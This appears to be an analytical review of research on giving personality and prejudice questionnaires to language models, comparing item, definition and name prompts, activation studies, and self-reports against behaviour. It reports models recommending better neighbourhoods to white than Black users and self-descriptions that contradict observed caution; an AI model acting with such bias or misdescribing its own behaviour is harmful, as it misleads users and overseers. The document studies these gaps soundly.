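Language models can predict how traits are related better than text similarity can. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave models the answers of 816 people in China to 20 Big Five items and had the models predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, self-compassion and resilience. They then compared the correlations between scales in the predictions with those in the human data.

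The semantic baseline uses the text similarity between Big Five items and target items as weights in a linear formula, and corrects the direction of reverse-scored items. $R^2$ is the share of variation in one set of correlations that the other explains. The slope is above 1 when the predictions exaggerate the human correlations.

| Predictions | $R^2$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | .92 | 1.42 |
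| Semantic baseline | .52 | 0.99 |

The difference in $R^2$ is large enough to conclude that Gemini relied on more than the similarity this measure captures. Liu and colleagues go further and describe the result as genuine psychological reasoning. But Gemini could also have learned from psychology articles that neurotic people tend to report more stress. Their baseline used only one program to measure similarity, and a stronger one might have reduced the difference.

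They also treat the steep slope as a sign of abstraction, which is less convincing. When they added noise to the predictions of an ordinary linear regression model trained on the human data, its slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12 as the noise increased. A slope above 1 can evidently arise without reasoning, because predictions are less noisy than people's answers.

The models were much less accurate about individuals than about the overall pattern. Across five models, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was .37 to .44. Some of this error is unavoidable, since nobody's Big Five answers fully determine their stress or resilience.

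One variant of the experiment nearly replaced the items with a description. The model received only a short summary of the person, drawn from its own earlier reasoning, instead of the person's 20 answers. The average correlation fell slightly, from .37 to .35 for Gemini and from .44 to .40 for Claude. The summary evidently kept most of what the models had used from the items, although it describes a person and not a construct.

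### Constructs in a model's activations

Other researchers have looked for constructs in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, studied 14 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using data on 16 subscales from 272 Taiwanese students. For each subscale, they gave a model two kinds of persona, one with the highest possible answers on that subscale and one with the lowest, and set all the other answers at random. They used the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of persona as the direction for the construct.

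If the model relates constructs to each other as people's answers do, subscales that correlate in people should have similar directions in the model. In the three largest instruction-tuned models, the similarities between directions correlated .37, .42 and .66 with the human correlations. In the base models, this correlation never exceeded .14.

Hsu and colleagues then removed the part of this match that the items' text similarity could account for. The average across the 14 models barely changed, from .115 to .113, and no model's figure fell by more than .03. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that shared word meaning explains the match. However, human correlations can be negative, as between life satisfaction and loneliness, and cosine similarity detects opposites poorly. Word meaning could therefore still explain part of the match that remained.

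They also removed the questionnaire's name from the prompt for one model and 50 of the students. The match between predicted and human correlations was .75 without the name and .73 with it. The name evidently added little when the items were present, but this doesn't show how the model would respond to a name alone.

To test whether the directions affect answers, they added the directions to a model's activations while it was responding. In one run with Llama 8B, the pattern of changes across subscales correlated .28 with the human correlations ($p$ = .009). In a run with the directions from the persona comparison, the correlation was .14, which was not statistically significant. These interventions show that changing activations can change answers, but not that the model normally uses the directions to answer.

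Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, studied the step from an item to its label more directly. They gave Llama 3 8B each of the 60 items of the Big Five Inventory-2 and asked it to name the trait. They looked for neurons (single units in the network) that were more active for one trait's items than for other traits' items. They then raised the activity of the neurons for a target trait and lowered the activity of those for the correct trait.

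The researchers measured the effect on a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, and on the model's own answer. The probe's output switched to the target trait in more than 80 per cent of cases for some traits, and seldom switched to a third trait. The model's answer was harder to change. It switched to the target in up to about half of cases, often switched to a different trait instead, and hardly changed for conscientiousness and open-mindedness. Intervening in only one layer of the network had almost no effect on the answer.

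This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, but the intervention was broad. It altered the top 30 per cent of neurons for each trait, and the researchers report no comparison with an equally large random set. The experiment also does not rule out shared word meaning as an explanation. A sentence encoder can match most published items to their traits from the wording, so neurons that distinguish the traits might respond to the same semantic similarities.

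### Which results would exceed the baseline

| Result | Does similarity of wording predict it? |
|---|---|
| The item, definition and name of a construct get similar scores | Yes |
| Answers to items about the same trait are correlated | Yes |
| "Conscientiousness" gets a high score and "carelessness" a low one | Cosine similarity doesn't, but knowing that the words are opposites does |
| Answers to a trait's name are related to other traits' items as in people, after adjustment for text similarity | No |
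| Changing a construct's activations shifts answers to its item, definition and name, but not to similarly worded texts about other constructs | No |

To look for the fourth result, a researcher could have a model answer as several hundred different personas and correlate its answers to each name with its answers to each other trait's items. The researcher would then compare these correlations with the human ones for the same pairs of traits. Suppose the two sets correlate .60, and each correlates .50 with text similarity (all figures are invented). The partial correlation is

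$$\frac{0.60-0.50\times0.50}{1-0.50^2}=0.47,$$

so most of the agreement remains. If each correlated .75 with text similarity instead, the partial correlation would be only .09, and wording would explain nearly all of the same raw agreement.

The test has little power if the chosen traits are related in people about as closely as their items are in wording. A better test includes pairs for which these relationships differ, such as traits that correlate strongly in people although their items share little wording. A model that reproduced the human pattern for those pairs would need more than text similarity, though it could still have learned the relationship from a psychology textbook.

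## From stable answers to claims about the model

Researchers who compare an item, a definition and a name usually want to conclude something about the model, for instance that it is conscientious. What they can conclude depends first on which of these three levels of prompt get the same answer. In the table below, two levels "agree" if the researcher has shown that their answers are equivalent within a margin chosen in advance. They "differ" if the gap between their answers clearly exceeds both that margin and the usual variation between paraphrases.

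| Pattern | Ruled out | Explanations that remain | Condition that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | A large net effect of the items' extra wording | Response bias, a desirable answer, recognition of the construct, shared word meaning, a real tendency | An opposite label and an invented name, then a test of behaviour |
| Only items differ | That a short prompt can replace the items | Incidental content such as chores, narrower coverage, response bias combined with reverse-scoring | Directly scored items alone, then new items about other behaviours |
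| Only labels differ | That the name alone fixes the answer, since the definition prompt contains it too | A label prior that departs from the definition, a default answer when there is little to rate, the name's approving tone | An invented name alone, then an opposite label |
| Only definitions differ | A steady effect of concreteness, since the most and least concrete prompts agree | A definition of something else, confusion from naming both ends of the trait in one line | A second definition of the same concept that names only the high end |
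| None agree | A single score that holds for every kind of prompt | Several effects at once, unstable answers, three different constructs | More wordings per level, then the name and definition varied separately |

A model that gives every prompt the same number can also fall in the second row, because reverse-scoring changes only its score on the items. Its answers then appear to depend strongly on the items, even though they are the same for all three prompts.

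Real results may fit none of the five patterns. Suppose the scores are 4.0 for items, 4.2 for definitions and 4.4 for labels, and the margin is 0.3. The definition score is within the margin of both other scores, but the item and label scores differ by more than the margin. This looks like a gradual change, and forcing it into one of the patterns would hide that. With few wordings, the most likely outcome is that some pairs are neither clearly different nor clearly equivalent.

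### From surviving rewording to having a trait

People are tempted to make claims about the model when they see the result in the first row. Suppose a model scores 4.2 for conscientiousness at all three levels. To conclude from this that the model is conscientious, we need at least six premises.

1. The model gives the same answer to the items, the definition and the name.
2. The agreement does not come from a habit of answering, such as agreeing with everything or choosing whatever sounds good.
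3. All three prompts ask about what the researcher means by conscientiousness.
4. Conscientiousness, in that sense, is something a language model can have.
5. The model's conscientiousness causes its answers.
6. Its conscientiousness also affects what it does when nobody is giving it a questionnaire.

Comparing levels can establish only that the answers stay the same. Opposite labels and equally desirable pairs of statements can support the claim about answering habits, and invented names help to show what the prompts are about. Rewording the prompts provides no evidence for or against the last three premises.

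Zhicheng Lin takes the requirement behind the fourth and fifth from a causal theory of validity, which holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists in whatever is being tested and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Human anxiety, for example, presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that language models have either. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) addressed a similar question by assessing whether the content of five Big Five questionnaires suits language models at all before giving the best of the five to 244 models.

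Redefining the trait can make the fourth premise easier to defend. Lin suggests that conscientiousness in a model might mean well-organised responses and careful instruction-following, with no reference to self-discipline. A language model can certainly have that trait. But the third premise then becomes harder to defend, because "Get chores done right away" isn't about well-organised responses, and the word "conscientiousness" on its own may not be either. The argument is valid only if the word means the same thing throughout.

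Which premises matter depends on what one takes a trait to be. If a trait is just a pattern of behaviour, the sixth premise matters most and the fifth adds little, but the fifth is essential if a trait is an internal state that produces behaviour. Either way, the researcher needs evidence from outside the questionnaire.

### Outputs, representations and behaviour

Much of the confusion goes away if researchers say which of three claims they are making.

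| Claim about | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs under given prompts | "Across these 15 wordings, the model rated itself 4.2 for conscientiousness on average." | Enough wordings, and checks for response bias |
| What the model represents | "The model represents itself as conscientious, and this produces its ratings." | Interventions on its activations |
| How it will behave | "The model will check its work on long tasks." | Observations of long tasks |

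The claim about outputs can be worth making by itself. Berent and Sansiveri made roughly this kind of claim when they reported dualist responses from GPT-3 without attributing beliefs about minds to it.

Evidence that a model has the concept of conscientiousness doesn't show that it represents itself as conscientious. A disorganised person can still define the word, and neurons that respond to conscientiousness items may encode the definition rather than any self-description. Asking the model to explain its rating doesn't resolve this, because, as Lin warns, a written chain of reasoning is also generated text and may be fabricated.

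A model's representation of itself also does not guarantee matching behaviour. A model could represent itself as careful, and answer accordingly under every wording, but still make careless mistakes. The claim about behaviour is the easiest of the three to test directly, and two studies have done so.

### Tests of prejudice and what models then did

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires written for people. They paired each questionnaire with a task in which the models might show the same attribute.

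| Attribute | Questionnaire | Task | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 22 items | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | How far the letters use stereotypically male words for men and female words for women |
| Racism | 8 items | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to users who say they are white or Black | How much better off the neighbourhoods recommended to white users are |
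| Morality | 30 items | Advise on 227 dilemmas | Share of advice that favours a value such as respect for authority |

The questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Sexism correlated .47 with racism. Respect for authority correlated .43 with benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection, and concern for fairness correlated −.37 with hostile sexism. Jung and colleagues take this as support for the tests, but it is weak evidence. With 17 models, a rank correlation must reach about .49 to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and none of these correlations does.

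The models' questionnaire scores did not match their behavior on the tasks. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so the models that behaved worst tended to get the least prejudiced scores. For the moral values the correlations were negative or weakly positive. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

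Model size may explain part of the racism result. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap between neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users rose from 0.86 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 3.21 in the 72-billion one, measured as a sum of seven standardised indicators such as income and unemployment. Larger models also tended to get lower racism scores on the questionnaire. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had a gap of only 0.01, but it also changed every answer on the racism scale when the answer options were reversed. It may have looked fair because it made little use of anything in the prompt, including the user's race.

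The sexism task has a flaw in its word lists. The stereotypically female words include "her" and "him" but not "his". Since "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", a letter about a woman will contain more of these words than an identical letter about a man. Each model's score is the average of five ratios, and the mean score across models was 1.62, where 1 means no stereotyping. If the other four ratios were 1, a ratio of 4.1 for this list would produce that average. A model's sexism score may therefore partly measure how often it uses pronouns, so the racism task is better evidence of a mismatch.

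Jung and colleagues also reworded every item. On average, models kept their original answers to between 57 and 63 per cent of the items, depending on the questionnaire. The article does not report whether models with stable answers also behaved better, but this can be calculated from its tables. Models that kept more of their answers tended to show a larger racial gap in housing recommendations (rank correlation .76 across the 16 models that completed the task). For sexism the correlation was −.19, which is indistinguishable from zero. Size is again a likely cause, since larger models tend to be both steadier and more responsive to details about the user. Whatever the cause, anyone who used stable answers as a sign of good behaviour would have chosen some of the models with the largest racial gaps.

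### A questionnaire written for models

One could object that these tests failed because they were written for people. To address this, Contreras used items about things chatbots do, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, left 100 items in five scales. The scales are responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusals), boldness (original and confident opinions) and verbosity (unrequested extras such as disclaimers).

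To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that could bring out these tendencies without asking for them. Each of the 25 models answered each request five times, producing 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on all five scales, and three language models rated all 2,500.

| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Same, corrected for measurement error | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
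|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .26 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | −.18 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.18 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .14 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .71 | .20 | .53 |

The correction divides each correlation by the highest value that the reliabilities of the two measures allow. For guardedness, the reliabilities are .94 and .62, so the maximum is about .76 and the correlation of −.14 becomes −.18.

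Of the five traits, guardedness had the most reliable human ratings, and people and model judges agreed most about it, so the models do seem to differ in how cautious they are. Their self-descriptions didn't reflect those differences. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average (0.32 standard deviations below the mean), but raters placed it 1.92 standard deviations above the mean.

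Verbosity was the closest match, though self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). Contreras thinks the scale reflects unrequested elaboration more than length.

With only 25 models, each of these figures is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for verbosity runs from −.18 to .70, and confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The average across the five scales is more precise, at .09 with an interval from −.07 to .18. The study is evidence against a moderate match overall, but only weak evidence about any single scale, except perhaps guardedness.

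In the responsiveness row, self-reports matched the model judges' ratings much better than people's ratings (.53 against .18), although the judges and the people had rated replies from the same models. A researcher who checked a questionnaire only against ratings by another language model would have concluded that it works. The difference was just significant ($p$ = .04) in a single uncorrected test, so it needs to be replicated.

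Contreras did not test paraphrases, and says the gap could come from the survey format rather than from self-description itself. Both studies also compare models with one another. A correlation near zero means that the questionnaire fails to rank models by their behaviour, but every model could still be right that it is, say, fairly helpful. To test a claim about one model, researchers could train it to behave more cautiously and check whether its self-rating changes to match.

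### What a questionnaire can still do

Test results and behaviour can differ because one is more general than the other, even when the self-description is not misleading. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (2025) draws on the correspondence principle, a finding from social psychology that a measure predicts an outcome better when the two are equally specific. In one study, people's judgements of a case about workplace discrimination over Black hairstyles depended more on their attitudes to Afro-textured hair than on their general attitudes to Black people.

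Jung and colleagues asked for general opinions about women and then counted words in letters for two named people, so their two measures were poorly matched. Contreras matched the measures more closely and still found a gap, so poor matching can't fully explain it.

Items, definitions and names differ in generality, which matters when comparing them. The word "conscientiousness" covers everything from punctuality to thoroughness, so a fair test of a model's answer about it would average results across many kinds of task. The item "Get chores done right away" should predict promptness and perhaps little else. If a name predicted a single task badly, researchers would need to try a broader set of tasks before concluding that the name is a poor predictor.

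Stability also remains a necessary check for many claims, even though it proves little by itself. Low reliability limits how well a score can predict anything. With a reliability of .40, to use Lin's example, the highest correlation to expect is .63, however good the theory behind the test. An item score that changes with every paraphrase can therefore be dismissed without testing behaviour at all. (A gap between levels is a different matter, since the item and the name may be asking about different things.)

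Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, in *AI Psychometrics*, defend questionnaires on more modest grounds. They treat them as diagnostic tools and describe models as having traits only "metaphorically speaking". They argue that training texts contain traces of the personalities, values and biases of the people who wrote them, and that a model inevitably picks some of these up. A questionnaire could then help show that a new version of a chatbot describes itself differently from the last one, whether or not it has real traits. This seems right, as long as nobody uses the result to decide whether the chatbot is safe to deploy. A low racism score, for example, would have been the wrong reason to trust the larger models with housing advice.

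Measures made for models can also do better than Contreras found. Lin describes a test by Ma and colleagues that measures whether a model leans positive or negative across 5,000 neutral words, without asking the model about itself. The scores correlated above .85 with the sentiment of text the model later wrote. That correlation is far stronger than any in the table above, but the test and the outcome are closely related, since both measure sentiment in what the model produces. Lin also cites work in which models chose between actions in detailed scenarios, and their scores on different traits were related in sensible ways. The promising designs tend to sample what the model does rather than ask it to describe itself.

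### Prompts that say too little or too much

In his workflow for this kind of research, Lin discusses a trade-off in how much detail to include when writing such items. With too little detail, the model might respond to a different task from the one the researcher intended. For example, it might treat a choice of gambles meant to measure risk aversion as an exercise in calculating expected values. But too much detail dictates the answer. "Describe how a highly conscientious person would organize their week" mainly tests whether the model can follow an instruction.

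The bare label is vague. Given only "Conscientiousness" and a five-point scale, a model might rate how well the word describes it or how admirable the trait is. A definition reduces this ambiguity, but it can also leave little room for disagreement. If it read "Conscientiousness: doing what the user asks, carefully and completely", most chatbots would almost have to agree, because their developers trained them to do exactly that. A high score would then show that the model recognises a description of what it was trained to do.

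To judge whether a prompt is too vague or determines the answer, researchers can ask whether a model could reasonably give different answers without misunderstanding the question. This is a better guide than length, since "I am always prepared" doesn't specify what the model is prepared for, while the equally short "Be conscientious" leaves nothing to measure. Researchers can test a prompt by having the model answer as several people with opposite habits. If the careless ones rate themselves as high as the careful ones, the prompt probably determines the answer, or the model isn't using the descriptions.

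Lin is similarly cautious about naming the result. By default, he would name a score after the behaviour it records, such as "response-organization tendency". A name like "conscientiousness-analogous response patterns" requires an argument that the behaviour plays a similar theoretical role, and plain "conscientiousness" requires evidence that the measure works equivalently in people and models. If a rating stayed the same when the prompt changed from items to a definition to a name, "stable self-rating on conscientiousness prompts" would be accurate.
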